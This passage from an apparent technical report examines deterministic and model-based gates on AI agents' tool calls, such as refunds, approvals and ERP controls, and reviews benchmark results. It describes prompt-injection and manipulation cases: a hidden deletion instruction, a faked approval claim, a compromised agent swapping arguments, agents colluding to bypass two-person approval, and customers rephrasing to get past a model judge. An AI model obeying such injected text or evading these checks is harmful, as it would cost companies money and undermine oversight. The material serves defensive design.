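A missing figure can have the same effect. If the lookup returns nothing and the code treats the missing figure as zero, the gate again calculates that $300 is left. As with missing arguments in Cedar, the retailer should allow a refund only if the records show enough money left, rather than reject it only if they show too little. Yu and colleagues prefer the first wording for rules about confirmation and authorization because it blocks the call when a fact is missing.

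The hardest error to notice is a total that is current and complete in one system but not across the company. If the shops record their refunds in a separate system, a customer can get $180 back at the counter and the full $300 from the agent, even though the gate works correctly on the records it has. To prevent this, whoever writes the rule has to know beforehand where the retailer's refunds come from.

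### Two refunds at the same moment

Even a live query can be out of date by the time the money moves. O-17 has $120 left to refund. A customer has two chats open, and in each the agent proposes a refund of $100:

| Step | Call A | Call B | Total paid back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads $120 left and allows | | $180 |
| 2 | | Gate reads $120 left and allows | $180 |
| 3 | Tool pays $100 | | $280 |
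| 4 | | Tool pays $100 | $380 |

Both checks were correct when they ran, but together the calls pay out $200, which is $80 too much. If each call then writes back its own total, $180 + $100, the order record shows only $280, and the overpayment doesn't appear in it.

Peng and Wu reproduced this on a larger scale with 256 simultaneous transfers from a budget that had room for 50. In one version, the program looked up the amount already spent and passed it to Cedar with each request. On average, about 81 transfers went through. Cedar applied its rule correctly each time, but other transfers were changing the figure it relied on.

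Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much a separate check helps against such races. They used a PostgreSQL database and sixteen computer administration operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. In the main test, another program changed the data at the worst possible moment, between the check and the write. Five of the eleven kinds of trial were dangerous. Checking before writing gave an unsafe result in 45.5% of trials, the same as not checking, so the check caught none of the dangerous changes.

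When changes came at random moments, a separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. That low rate is reassuring for accidents but less so for refunds, because a customer who discovers the gap can open two chats on purpose, and an agent that sends several calls at once can create the overlap itself.

One remedy is a lock. Call A locks order O-17, and call B waits until A has read the balance, paid the refund and updated the record. B then fails because only $20 is left. The lock should cover only the order, since a system-wide lock makes unrelated customers wait for each other. In Peng and Wu's tests, when each transfer needed 10 milliseconds of work under the lock, a global lock allowed 52.7 transfers per second, and locks on individual budgets allowed 86.4. With no such delay, the global lock was slightly faster because it is simpler. A lock protects only against programs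 that use it, so the race can still occur if an employee's refund screen skips it.

The check can also go inside the write itself:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = refunded + 100
WHERE  id = 'O-17'
  AND  refunded + 100 <= paid;
```

The database runs the comparison and the change as one step. Call A raises the refunded amount to $280. Call B waits for A, the database tests the condition again with the new figure, and 380 is more than 300, so B changes nothing. The program sees that B updated no rows and doesn't pay. Zheng and colleagues compared this with other methods under the same worst-case timing:

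| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked a write | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Write only if the record's version is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if the condition still holds | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the record, check, write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

The second method uses a version number that increases whenever the record changes. It is safe but crude, because even correcting the delivery address on O-17 makes the refund fail unnecessarily. The software also has to store the version number itself rather than take it from the language model's call. When Zheng and colleagues used the number in the model's call, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. In a serializable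 transaction, the database guarantees the same result as if the transactions had run one after another, and makes the program retry when it can't.

The conditional write is the best choice for O-17 as long as both amounts are in the order's own row. Many systems instead keep each refund as a row in a separate table and add them up when needed. Then two calls can each add up the old rows before either inserts a new one. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in a rule that allowed a file's deletion only if no row in another table referred to it. Adding that check to the write didn't help when the two operations overlapped. The unsafe deletions stopped once both programs locked the file's row first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. For refunds, every program would lock the order's row before adding them up.

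The retailer can't include the payment provider in a database transaction, because the provider is a separate company with its own database. Instead of keeping O-17 locked while it waits for the provider's answer, which might take many seconds, the retailer can reserve the money. In one short transaction, it sets aside $100 of the remaining $120. It then sends the refund request to the provider with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the provider recognise a repeated request and pay only once. If the provider confirms, the reserved $100 becomes a refund, and if it refuses, the $100 becomes available again. If no answer comes, the money stays reserved until the retailer finds out what happened. While the $100 is reserved, only $20 is available to call B. A reservation can also hold the money while a manager considers a call.

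Reservations need more bookkeeping. In Peng and Wu's 10-millisecond test, they were about 1.2 times as fast as the global lock, compared with about 1.6 times for ordinary locks on individual budgets. Peng and Wu tested reservations only inside their own database. They outline a version for outside services like the payment provider but leave it to future work.

Moving the check into the database also puts the refund limit in the tool's code, where a compliance officer can't easily read or change it. Peng and Wu built MasuGate to avoid this. It keeps the rules in separate policy files. Each tool declares which totals it reads and changes, and MasuGate locks those totals from the check until the write. It let exactly 50 of the 256 transfers through. Across five sample rule changes, 4 lines of trusted code had to change, compared with 22 when the rules were part of that code. Peng and Wu wrote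 these small examples themselves, so the ratio may not hold for a real payment system.

A retailer without such a system can check twice. An early gate catches most bad calls and tells the agent why it blocked them, and a conditional write or reservation catches the rest. Returning the reason is useful at both checks. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that a record's version had changed, the agents retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. That fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and the current value.

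### When the gate itself fails

Eventually the gate will crash or the payment records will be unavailable. The retailer has to decide in advance whether refunds then run unchecked ("fail open") or stop ("fail closed").

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open. If a gate raises an error, their software records it and runs the call. They did this so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block good calls, which is reasonable in a benchmark where no money is at stake. AI SDK and COAZ instead block the call if the policy engine can't return a decision.

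The argument for failing closed is that failures don't happen at random. Databases tend to time out when they are busiest, so a gate that fails open might let every refund through on the day of the biggest sale. Anyone who finds an input that crashes such a gate can switch it off whenever they like. Delaying a refund by an hour annoys a customer, but the retailer may never recover a refund it shouldn't have paid.

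But blocking can do harm too. If a bank's agent can freeze stolen cards and its gate fails closed during an outage, thieves have more time to spend. A gate that fails closed also limits the reliability of the whole service. If the gate works 99.9% of the time, the agent can't issue refunds for about 43 minutes a month.

So it makes sense to choose separately for each tool. Freezing a card or looking up an order can go ahead, but a refund should wait. A retailer that can't tolerate the wait could allow refunds of up to $20 each during an outage, with a cap of $2,000 on their total. The gate would have to track that total itself, since the payment records are unavailable, but the most the retailer could lose is $2,000. A conditional write leaves less to decide, because if the database is down, the program can't record the refund and so doesn't pay it.

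A gate can also let a call through without any error because no rule covers it. AI SDK allows such calls by default, even though it blocks calls when the policy engine fails. If the retailer adds a tool called `issue_store_credit` and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can give away store credit without limit. AI SDK's documentation shows how to change the default to "deny", and a retailer whose agent can spend money should do so.

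## Rules in plain language, judged by a language model

The retailer's goodwill rule requires that the customer has had a "really poor experience", which neither the call's arguments nor the payment records can show. A model judge assesses this by reading the conversation, much as an employee would.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, let a company write its rules in ordinary English and have a language model apply them to each tool call. According to Google Cloud, the system never translates the rules into a policy language. One sample rule disallows automated refunds above $75, so the system would reject a refund of $89.

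The check takes place between the model and the agent's own software:

1. The agent sends the conversation to its model, which replies with a proposed tool call.
2. Agent Gateway, the enforcement point, intercepts the reply and looks up the rules for that agent.
3. The policy engine, which is the decision point, receives the user's current request, the rules, the list of available tools, the conversation so far and the proposed call.
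4. A language model in the engine returns ALLOW or DENY, with a written reason.
5. After ALLOW, the reply reaches the agent unchanged. After DENY, the engine puts a denial message in its place, so the agent never receives the call.

The engine can't hold a call for a human decision. It runs two separate checks, and a call has to pass both. The intent check determines whether the call matches what the user requested. It is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules. The other check determines whether the call complies with the company's rules.

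Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example, a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only rule is that before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to @example.com addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". There are three cases:

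- The agent proposes an email to the company's controller, and the engine allows it.
- The agent proposes an email to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account. The engine denies it under the rule.
- A planning document contains a hidden instruction to clear the drafts out of the Forecasts folder, and the agent proposes the deletion after reading it. The intent check blocks the call, since the user never requested a deletion and the company's rule doesn't permit one.

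One line of code could check that an address ends in @example.com, but deciding whether an email contains unreleased results requires reading the email. A simpler rule against all email to outside addresses would also stop harmless messages to suppliers. In the deletion case, the agent has permission to delete drafts, and only the conversation shows that nobody asked it to.

### What Google says the judge can't do

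Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. She recommends trying the rules in dry run mode first. In this mode, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the engine records a verdict and a reason for every call but blocks nothing. A retailer could use it to submit the same refund several times and see whether the verdict changes.

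The engine also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece while the model is still writing. Many chat services stream so that customers can start reading sooner. A streamed call produces either an error or no verdict, so the retailer would have to turn streaming off for the agent's model calls.

The judge has access only to the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. In the finance example, someone has to put the earnings date in the agent's instructions. If they forget to update it next quarter, the judge may treat the results as already public.

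An earnings date changes four times a year, but the refundable balance is different for every order, so the agent's standing instructions can't include the $180 already refunded on O-17. If the agent had looked up the order first, the judge could find that amount in the conversation, but would still have to do the subtraction correctly. Without that lookup, the judge could not determine that $150 is too much.

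### The argument for a model judge

The case for using a model judge anyway has three premises:

1. Many business rules resist coding.
2. A language model can apply those rules to a proposed call.
3. The model's errors are tolerable.

If all three are true, a company should let a model apply the rules it can't code. Each of them is partly true.

### Do business rules resist coding?

Google's own advice on writing rules counts against this premise. Google Cloud recommends exact limits because a language model handles "$50 limit" better than "reasonable" or "expensive". Its examples of good rules restrict servers to two regions, cap their running time at 72 hours and limit account credits to $50. The judge is therefore most reliable on rules that a programmer could write in a few lines of code. One of Google's bad examples forbids giving money back to "angry shoppers", which is much closer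 to the retailer's goodwill rule.

Some clear rules are still hard to code because the evidence is in the conversation. Code can't easily tell whether the customer asked to cancel the order or only asked what cancelling would cost, or whether the agent stated the amount before the customer said yes. Such questions are common in customer service. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analysed the policies in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and put the share of procedural requirements, such as identifying the customer and getting confirmation, at 67.4% for the airline, 98% for the telephone company and about 100% for the retailer.

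A company can sometimes record this evidence where code can read it. If the customer confirms a refund by pressing a button, the confirmation becomes a field in a record. After a few changes like that, probably only a few rules would still need a language model to judge them, including the goodwill rule.

### Can a model apply them?

Kang and colleagues tested code-based and model-based guards on the same 50 airline tasks, with GPT 5.4 as the agent and four runs per task. The agent must refuse a forbidden change in 24 tasks and complete a permitted one in the other 26.

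| Guard | Success when the agent must refuse | Success when the change is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard (code) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard (model checks each change) | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide (model guides the whole procedure) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard halved the agent's success on permitted changes. This suggests that it blocked many valid calls, although the table counts completed tasks, not blocked calls. PolicyGuard prevented every forbidden change without visibly reducing success on permitted ones. These results are good evidence that a model can apply a written policy. They are weaker evidence against enforcing the policy in code, because ToolGuard's rules are only one set, compiled automatically, and the airline gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote by hand raised overall success. PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide also come from the same research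 group.

On the 114 telephone-support tasks, checking each change with PolicyGuard raised success only from 38.4%, without a guard, to 40.6%. Agents often fail these tasks by skipping a troubleshooting step, and a skipped step produces no tool call to check. PolicyGuide tracks where the customer is in the procedure and gives the agent the next step, which raised success to 86.6%.

A more serious objection is that the judge reads text an attacker may have written, so a message that misleads the agent may mislead the judge too. Google's intent check is meant for hidden instructions in documents and emails, and it treats the user's request as trustworthy. But the refund agent's user is the customer. If a customer asks for another $150 on O-17, the refund call matches the user's intent.

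The rules check has a similar weakness. In another of Google's examples, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user types that a vice president has reviewed the brief and approved the $50,000 budget. The engine then allows the call because the conversation now documents an approval, even though nobody has asked the vice president. A company might accept unverified claims like this from its own employees, but a retailer can't accept them from customers.

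One response is to tell the judge what counts as evidence. PolicyGuide instructs its model to accept facts about eligibility only from tool results, and to take only the user's choices and consent from the user's messages. This would keep the judge from relying on the invented approval, as long as the model follows the instruction. Withholding the customer's messages would be safer, but then the judge couldn't apply rules about what the customer said.

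Another reply is that an attacker now has to fool two models. Suppose a malicious message fools the agent 5% of the time and the judge 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the message fools both 0.5% of the time. If every message that fools the agent also fools the judge, the rate is still 5%. Since both models read the same message, the actual rate is likely somewhere in between.

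In Google's demonstration of a refund agent, deterministic checks outside the model enforce the hard limits. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a customer with a $149 order who tells the agent to refund $10,000, and the checks block the call. Google's reason for using them is that prompt injection can bypass an instruction in a system prompt, and a model update can change how the model responds to it. A judge's rules are also text in a prompt, so the same reasoning applies to them. Google also uses fixed rules to restrict outgoing links in its Gemini assistant because, according to its *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, no detector catches every injection attempt.

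### Are the errors tolerable?

Whether a language model's judgment is reliable enough depends on how often it errs and on the consequences of each error. In *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a tool when it judges only whether the agent's chosen tool fits the user's task. One model call summarises the task from the conversation, and another compares the summary with the tool's name and description.

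For their hardest test, they had language models play the user, the assistant and the tools. In some conversations, the assistant had secret instructions to use an irrelevant tool while appearing helpful. The test set had 1,036 conversations with a relevant tool and 834 with an irrelevant one. These are the results for conversations with several user turns:

| Model used as judge | Irrelevant calls permitted | Legitimate calls blocked |
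|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 2% |

The judges' decisions were compared only with the correct labels. The judges stopped 80 to 90% of the irrelevant calls, all of which would have gone through without a check. On an easier set of single requests, they let through 2 to 8% of the irrelevant calls and blocked at most 2% of the legitimate ones. Newer models would probably do better, but El Helou and colleagues concluded that such checks aren't yet enough on their own for high-stakes work.

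Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 20 of them improper. A judge with Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates would stop 18 of the 20 but also block about 69 of the 980 proper ones, so roughly four out of five denials would be mistakes. A judge with Claude Opus 4.6's rates would block only about 20 proper refunds but let 4 improper ones through.

An improper call is more likely to pass if the customer keeps trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Repeated attempts aren't fully independent, since the judge reads nearly the same text each time. But a customer can rephrase the request, and can learn what to change from a detailed reason for the denial. Google lets companies show a fixed denial message instead.

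The best reply is to put deterministic rules around the judge. Suppose code limits refunds on O-17 to the remaining $120, and the judge can deny a call but can't override the code. A customer who fools the judge then gets at most $120. That loss may be tolerable if the judge is enforcing a goodwill rule that no code could apply.

### A model drafts the rule and people review it

A company can use a model once, to write a deterministic rule, instead of using one on every call. Amazon's AgentCore works this way. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, someone types that the user "refund-agent" may process refunds when the amount is less than $500. A model uses the tools' schemas to turn the sentence into a Cedar rule much like the one the retailer wrote earlier. A person must then check that the rule matches the requirement.

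Any mistake in the rule is visible before any refund runs, and the finished rule always gives the same answer for the same input. A customer's message can't influence the rule, because the model's work is done before the customer writes.

The reviewer needs to read closely. AWS warns against sentences of the form "A or B and C". Suppose the retailer writes "allow refunds if the item is faulty or the customer is a gold member and the amount is under $100". An ordinary customer then returns a faulty $400 television. The rule allows the refund if the $100 limit applies only to gold members, but not if it applies to everyone. Both versions are valid Cedar. Testing a rule on old cases helps, as it did when Yu and colleagues found their backwards rule about overdue bills.

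AWS publishes no figures on how often the translation is right, how many violations the method blocks, or how many valid calls it refuses. The method also doesn't help with rules that are hard to express in code. AWS tells rule writers to replace "reasonable" with a number, so the retailer would have to change "a really poor experience" to something like "the parcel came at least ten days late" and supply the delay as an argument. The new rule would miss some customers who deserve a refund, but to write it, managers would have to agree on what they meant by a poor experience.

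### A model supplies facts to fixed rules

ActGov, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model at run time but leaves the decision to fixed rules. It reduces each proposed call and its context to a set of records, each with a few possible values. Code fills in the records it can compute, such as whether the task permits this tool. The model fills in those that require reading, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. The rules then combine the values and allow or deny the call.

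A model drafts these rules too, before deployment. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, then looks for any combination of records that the rules would allow but a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. The search can cover every case because the number of combinations is finite, but it can't detect an incorrect record. If the model labels an attacker's account number as the user's own, the resulting decision will follow the rules but rely on false information.

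Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against hidden instructions in the text that agents read. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, they used half of the 560 attack cases to develop the rules and the other half for testing. The baseline was the same agent without a defence:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with ActGov | Tasks completed when not under attack, without → with ActGov |
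|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

With ActGov, only one or two attacks in 280 succeeded. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark with more structured tasks, no attacks succeeded, compared with 3.1 to 6.9% without a defence. Zhang and colleagues didn't count wrongly blocked calls, which show up only as unfinished tasks. DeepSeek-v4-pro failed 10 of the 46 AgentDyn tasks it could otherwise complete, and on AgentDojo the four models' completion rates fell by between 4 and 14 percentage points.

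The rival defences mostly did worse than ActGov, especially on AgentDyn, where two of them completed no tasks. But on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, Progent, one of the rivals, completed 81.6% of tasks with 0.8% of attacks succeeding, while ActGov completed 75.5% of tasks.

The rules don't transfer well. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the DeepSeek agent completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks, and it was safe from attack mainly because it could do so little. A retailer would therefore have to develop rules from its own tools and cases. The tests also assume the user is honest, so they don't show how ActGov would handle a customer who lies about a parcel.

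### Code checks the records and a model checks the conversation

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which uses a language model before deployment to turn the company's policy into code and a list of yes-or-no questions. The code handles amounts, dates and counts from tool results. The questions cover evidence from the conversation, such as whether the user requested a cancellation or only asked about one.

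At run time, the questions go to Kev, a decision model that outputs a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. A company can therefore set the probability required before the gate acts. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. A formula then combines the answers and can, for example, let a cancellation pass if any one of several conditions holds. JevAct flags the call if the code finds a violation or the formula is false. The agent then gets the reasons and can try again.

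A test on the 50 airline tasks compared the parts, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task:

| Gate | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Decision model only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and decision model | 72.0% |
| Every change flagged once, right or wrong | 50.0% |

Most of the gain comes from code. The decision model adds 4 points, which is only two tasks and could be chance. Flagging everything once didn't help GPT-4.1, so a second look alone doesn't explain its gain. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, a second look at every change worked as well as the full gate.

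In the main tests, each agent attempted each task three times. All eight agents improved on the telephone-support tasks, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 16.9 percentage points on average. That gain disappeared when a different model played the customers. On the airline tasks, the share solved in all three runs rose for four agents and fell for two.

Task success doesn't show how many bad calls the judge caught, so the researchers also ran it on 260 airline calls already known to be right or wrong. Kev flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones. The strict threshold partly explains both the low false-alarm rate, 1.3%, and the low catch rate. Even a judge that answered every question correctly would have missed 42 of the wrong calls, because they were consistent with the policy and the mistake was about what the user wanted. An agent makes this kind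 of mistake when it refunds the wrong one of two eligible orders. JevAct's questions come from the policy, so catching such mistakes would take something like Google's intent check.

The code also made mistakes, at first flagging 11.3% of correct calls on airline tasks held back for testing. The compiling model then reviewed a sample of flagged calls from other tasks and repaired the code, which lowered the rate to 1.4%.

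After two flagged attempts, JevAct lets the agent's next proposal run without a check, so that the gate can't block an agent forever. This makes sense for an experiment on task success, but a persistent customer could use it to get an improper refund. A retailer would have to change this before using the design for refunds. The third attempt should be denied or go to a person.

### CASA: checking that the call is still the same call

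All these judges assume that the software between the model and the tool passes the call on faithfully. A judge that reads the model's reply may approve a $100 refund, and a faulty or compromised agent may then send one for $1,000. El Helou and colleagues designed CASA (Continuous Agent Semantic Authorization) with this in mind. It intercepts all traffic to and from the agent and combines the task check described above with five deterministic controls:

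- The tool descriptions that the model receives match those from the tool server.
- The model actually requested a tool call.
- The agent calls the tool that the model named.
- The arguments are the ones the model chose.
- The tool's result reaches the model unaltered.

In one of CASA's banking examples, the user asks for a transfer and the model fills in the right account number, but the agent replaces it with another. CASA compares the two numbers and blocks the transfer. In a second example, the bank reports a balance of 1,234, but the agent passes the model a balance of 0.

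El Helou and colleagues illustrate these controls with worked examples but don't report how often they block attacks or raise false alarms. Exact comparison should produce few false alarms, but some agents make legitimate calls that no model requested, and a company has to list those as exceptions.

They also give an example that the five controls miss. A compromised agent adds an instruction to the model's prompt, telling it to transfer 100 to another account before answering the user's question about a balance. The model obeys, so it did request the transfer, and the tool and arguments match its request. The task check is meant to catch this, because a transfer doesn't fit a question about a balance.

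CASA would still allow the $150 refund on O-17. The model requested it and nobody altered the amount, so the deterministic controls would not block it. The task check compares "get a refund for order O-17" with a tool that issues refunds, and its input doesn't include the amount.

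## Where the check sits in enterprise systems

CASA never receives the balance on O-17, which is in the retailer's accounting software. Business software had its own checks long before AI agents. Most large companies run purchasing, sales, stock and accounts on enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which can hold an order or a payment until somebody approves it. The same controls apply to an agent that works through the ERP system, although their designers had employees in mind.

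### A purchase order in SAP

SAP, the German software company, calls approving a document "releasing" it. SAP's *Implementation of a Release Procedure for Purchasing Documents* describes a company that requires approval for purchase orders above $5,000. The approver depends on the total:

| Release strategy | Total value of the order | Final approval |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | $5,000 to $10,000 | Project manager |
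| 02 | $10,000.01 to $15,000 | Department manager |
| 03 | Above $15,000.01 | Cost center manager |

An employee enters an order for telephones worth $7,000 and swivel chairs worth $4,500. (The quantities on SAP's page are ten times too high for these amounts. An order that size would cost $115,000 and go to the cost center manager.) The order then goes through four steps:

1. The system adds up the items and copies the total, $11,500, into a fixed set of fields along with other data from the order. Approval rules can read only these fields, so a company that wants a rule about anything else has to add a field first.
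2. The system compares the document type and the total with the values in each release strategy. Strategy 02 matches.
3. The system assigns strategy 02 to the order and blocks it, so the order can't go to the supplier.
4. The department manager releases the order, and the system can now send it.

SAP's *Define Release Procedure for Purchase Orders* explains how to require several approvers in a fixed order. With four approvers, for example, the third can't release the order until the first two have. A company can also restart the procedure when a later change raises the value of an item by a set percentage, such as 10%.

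Current versions of SAP's software also offer a newer method called flexible workflow. Its conditions can combine the net total with the currency, company code, material type and several other fields, according to SAP's *Setting Up Flexible Workflows in Purchasing*. SAP's *Processing Release Procedures for Purchase Requisitions* says companies can use both methods together.

The search in step 2 fails open, meaning that an order matching no strategy needs no approval. The company wants this for $4,000 of paper, but a $50,000 order also needs no approval if nobody wrote a strategy for its document type.

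An employee or an agent can also split the order. Two orders for telephones at $3,600 and $3,400 and one for chairs at $4,500 total the same $11,500, but none needs approval. The rule has the same weakness as with the three $300 refunds, because it adds up the items within one document but not across documents.

### Credit, invoices, payments and change freezes

Microsoft's ERP product, Dynamics 365 Finance, can block sales to customers who are poor credit risks. Grounds for a block include overdue invoices, an expired credit limit, a large order and heavy use of the available credit. An order that would take the café over its $5,000 limit goes on a hold list, where a credit manager can release or reject it. If the café pays its bill in the meantime, the company can run the rules again and release the order automatically, but a hold that a manager placed by hand stays until somebody lifts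 it.

The blocking rules cover ordinary sales orders but not point-of-sale orders, call center orders or free text invoices. If a retailer's agent enters sales as call center orders, the rules do not put them on the hold list, and the retailer may not notice.

Three-way matching compares a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. In Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, a company orders five machines at 8,000 each, receives all five and gets an invoice for five at 8,100. The invoice line passes because its price is 1.25% above the order price, within the company's 8% tolerance. Shipping has also risen, from 3,000 to 4,000, but the price checks on that line don't include it.

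In another of Microsoft's examples, two computers arrive but an interruption keeps the receiving clerk from recording them. The invoice line for the computers fails the match, although the company has the goods and the price is right. If the company's settings require approval for discrepancies, somebody has to approve this one before the invoice goes through. Otherwise processing can continue.

Companies often require two people to approve outgoing payments. The US government's catalogue of security controls calls this dual authorization. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* suggests rotating the duty among employees to reduce the risk of collusion.

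Not every SAP payment route supports several levels of approval. Bank Communication Management does, but it doesn't work with SAP's classic payment programs, according to Mastering SAP's *Track the Lifecycle of Your Payments with SAP Bank Communication Management*. SAP Business ByDesign supports only one approver for an outgoing check or transfer. SAP can also require a second person for changes to a company's bank accounts, but only for changes to fields marked as sensitive, according to a post on SAP Community.

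A check can enforce a change freeze with little more than the date, but somebody has to judge the exceptions. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) proposes a specification for gates on agents' actions. In one example, an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window. The change may be legitimate, perhaps because a password has leaked, so the gate suspends it until more information arrives or a person decides.

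### Separation of duties when an agent uses an employee's account

Dual authorization is one form of separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The person who orders goods shouldn't also approve the order, record the delivery and pay the invoice. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* explains that two people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone. An agency that can't divide the work has to compensate in another way, such as with more auditing.

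An agent can defeat two-person approval without breaking any rule in the ERP system. Suppose a clerk and her department manager use the same AI assistant, which works under the account of whoever is using it. The clerk's assistant reads a supplier's email and enters the $11,500 order. The manager tells his assistant to clear his approvals, and it releases the order. SAP's records show that one person entered the order and another released it, but neither has looked at it. One misleading sentence in the supplier's email could have influenced both steps.

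According to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), people can't approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other". A second agent helps only if the first can't act without it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes between adding agents that can each perform an action and adding agents that must act together. If either of two agents can release an order, an attacker has two targets. Requiring both to agree is safer, though less so if they run on the same model and read the same email.

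Some agent software has separation of duties built in. In *L3M* (2026), an agent can grant rights to the agents it creates but never to itself. L3M also provides a pattern in which no party both writes and runs the same program.

A more basic remedy is to give the agent its own account. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends a dedicated identity with a named owner, separate roles for reading and writing, and logs that record on whose behalf the agent acted. If the agent's account can enter purchase orders but can't release them, the department manager has to release them in a session the agent can't operate. The records also show which orders the clerk entered and which the agent entered.

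The company also has to check combinations of rights. The US control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says that separation-of-duties violations can span several systems. For example, an agent allowed to enter invoices in the ERP system and record deliveries in the warehouse system could get an invoice for undelivered goods through the three-way match, although each right looks harmless by itself.

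### Four places for a gate

A tool call passes through several pieces of software before any business record changes, and a company can put a gate in each of them:

| Place | What a check there can read | Who usually maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Business application | Current records and the account making the request | The application's owners, such as the finance department |
| Shared gateway | The tool, its arguments and the access token | A platform or security team |
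| Agent's runtime | The tool, its arguments and the agent's earlier steps | The agent's developers |
| Model's response | The conversation, the proposed call and the available tools | The team that manages access to models |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes a decision function that can run in a library inside the agent's application, in a small proxy beside it or in a central gateway. The paper argues that the protection is the same in each, provided that every call with side effects passes through the function and the agent can't change the policy. A demonstration simulated a compromised model with a fixed output, a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Without the function, LangChain, a popular agent framework, carried out the change. With it, the call failed because the account wasn't on the verified list.

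The evaluation covered only the library version, so the claim about the other placements is based on reasoning. That reasoning is sound, but few placements meet the coverage condition without extra work.

### Inside the business application

A gate inside the accounting software can check the current balance and record the refund in the same transaction. The gate applies to both employees and agents, and it still works if an attacker has taken over the agent.

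The accounting software has no access to the conversation, however, so it would allow a $120 refund on O-17 even if the customer had asked for an exchange. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that the back end determines what a credential may do, not what this agent should do for this task.

The gate also misses payments that take another route, such as through a payment program that the approval module doesn't support. It typically fails silently, because a rule never applies. One example is the order that matches no release strategy. SAP documents another, in which someone changes a fully approved purchase order and the expected new approval doesn't start.

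### At a shared gateway

A gateway, such as Amazon's AgentCore, can apply one set of rules to many tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a gateway may lack information about the user's task and about whether an untrusted document influenced the call. The gateway also has no balances unless it fetches them.

Its main weakness is that it covers only the tools routed through it. Many agents come with built-in tools for running commands, reading files or opening web pages, and these don't need the gateway. *aiAuthZ* (2026) offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

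- A program scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with those behind the gateway.
- The network lets the agent reach nothing except the gateway.
- Only the gateway holds passwords and keys, and it adds them to a call after authorizing it.

With the last remedy, an agent that finds another route to the payment system has no password to use there. But the gateway becomes a more valuable target. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may control any agent's model, but also that the enforcement points work correctly and the identities they receive are genuine. An error in the enforcement points or the identities breaks the protection for every agent at once. If a gateway that fails closed has an outage, it stops all the tools behind it, including those that only look things up.

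### In the agent's runtime: OpenAI's guardrails and approvals

The runtime is the software that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. A check in the runtime is easy to add, and it can use the agent's earlier steps, pause the run and send the agent the reason a call failed.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes two such controls in the company's kit for building agents. A tool guardrail is code that checks a function's arguments before it runs or its result afterwards. An approval pauses the run, as in OpenAI's example, where the developer marks a `cancel_order` tool as needing approval. When the model proposes a cancellation, the software records an "interruption" instead of running the function, and the developer's application approves or rejects the cancellation before the run continues.

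The sample code loops through the interruptions, printing each tool's name and then approving the call. This demonstrates the mechanism, but if a developer copies the code without adding a human reviewer, cancellations will be approved automatically.

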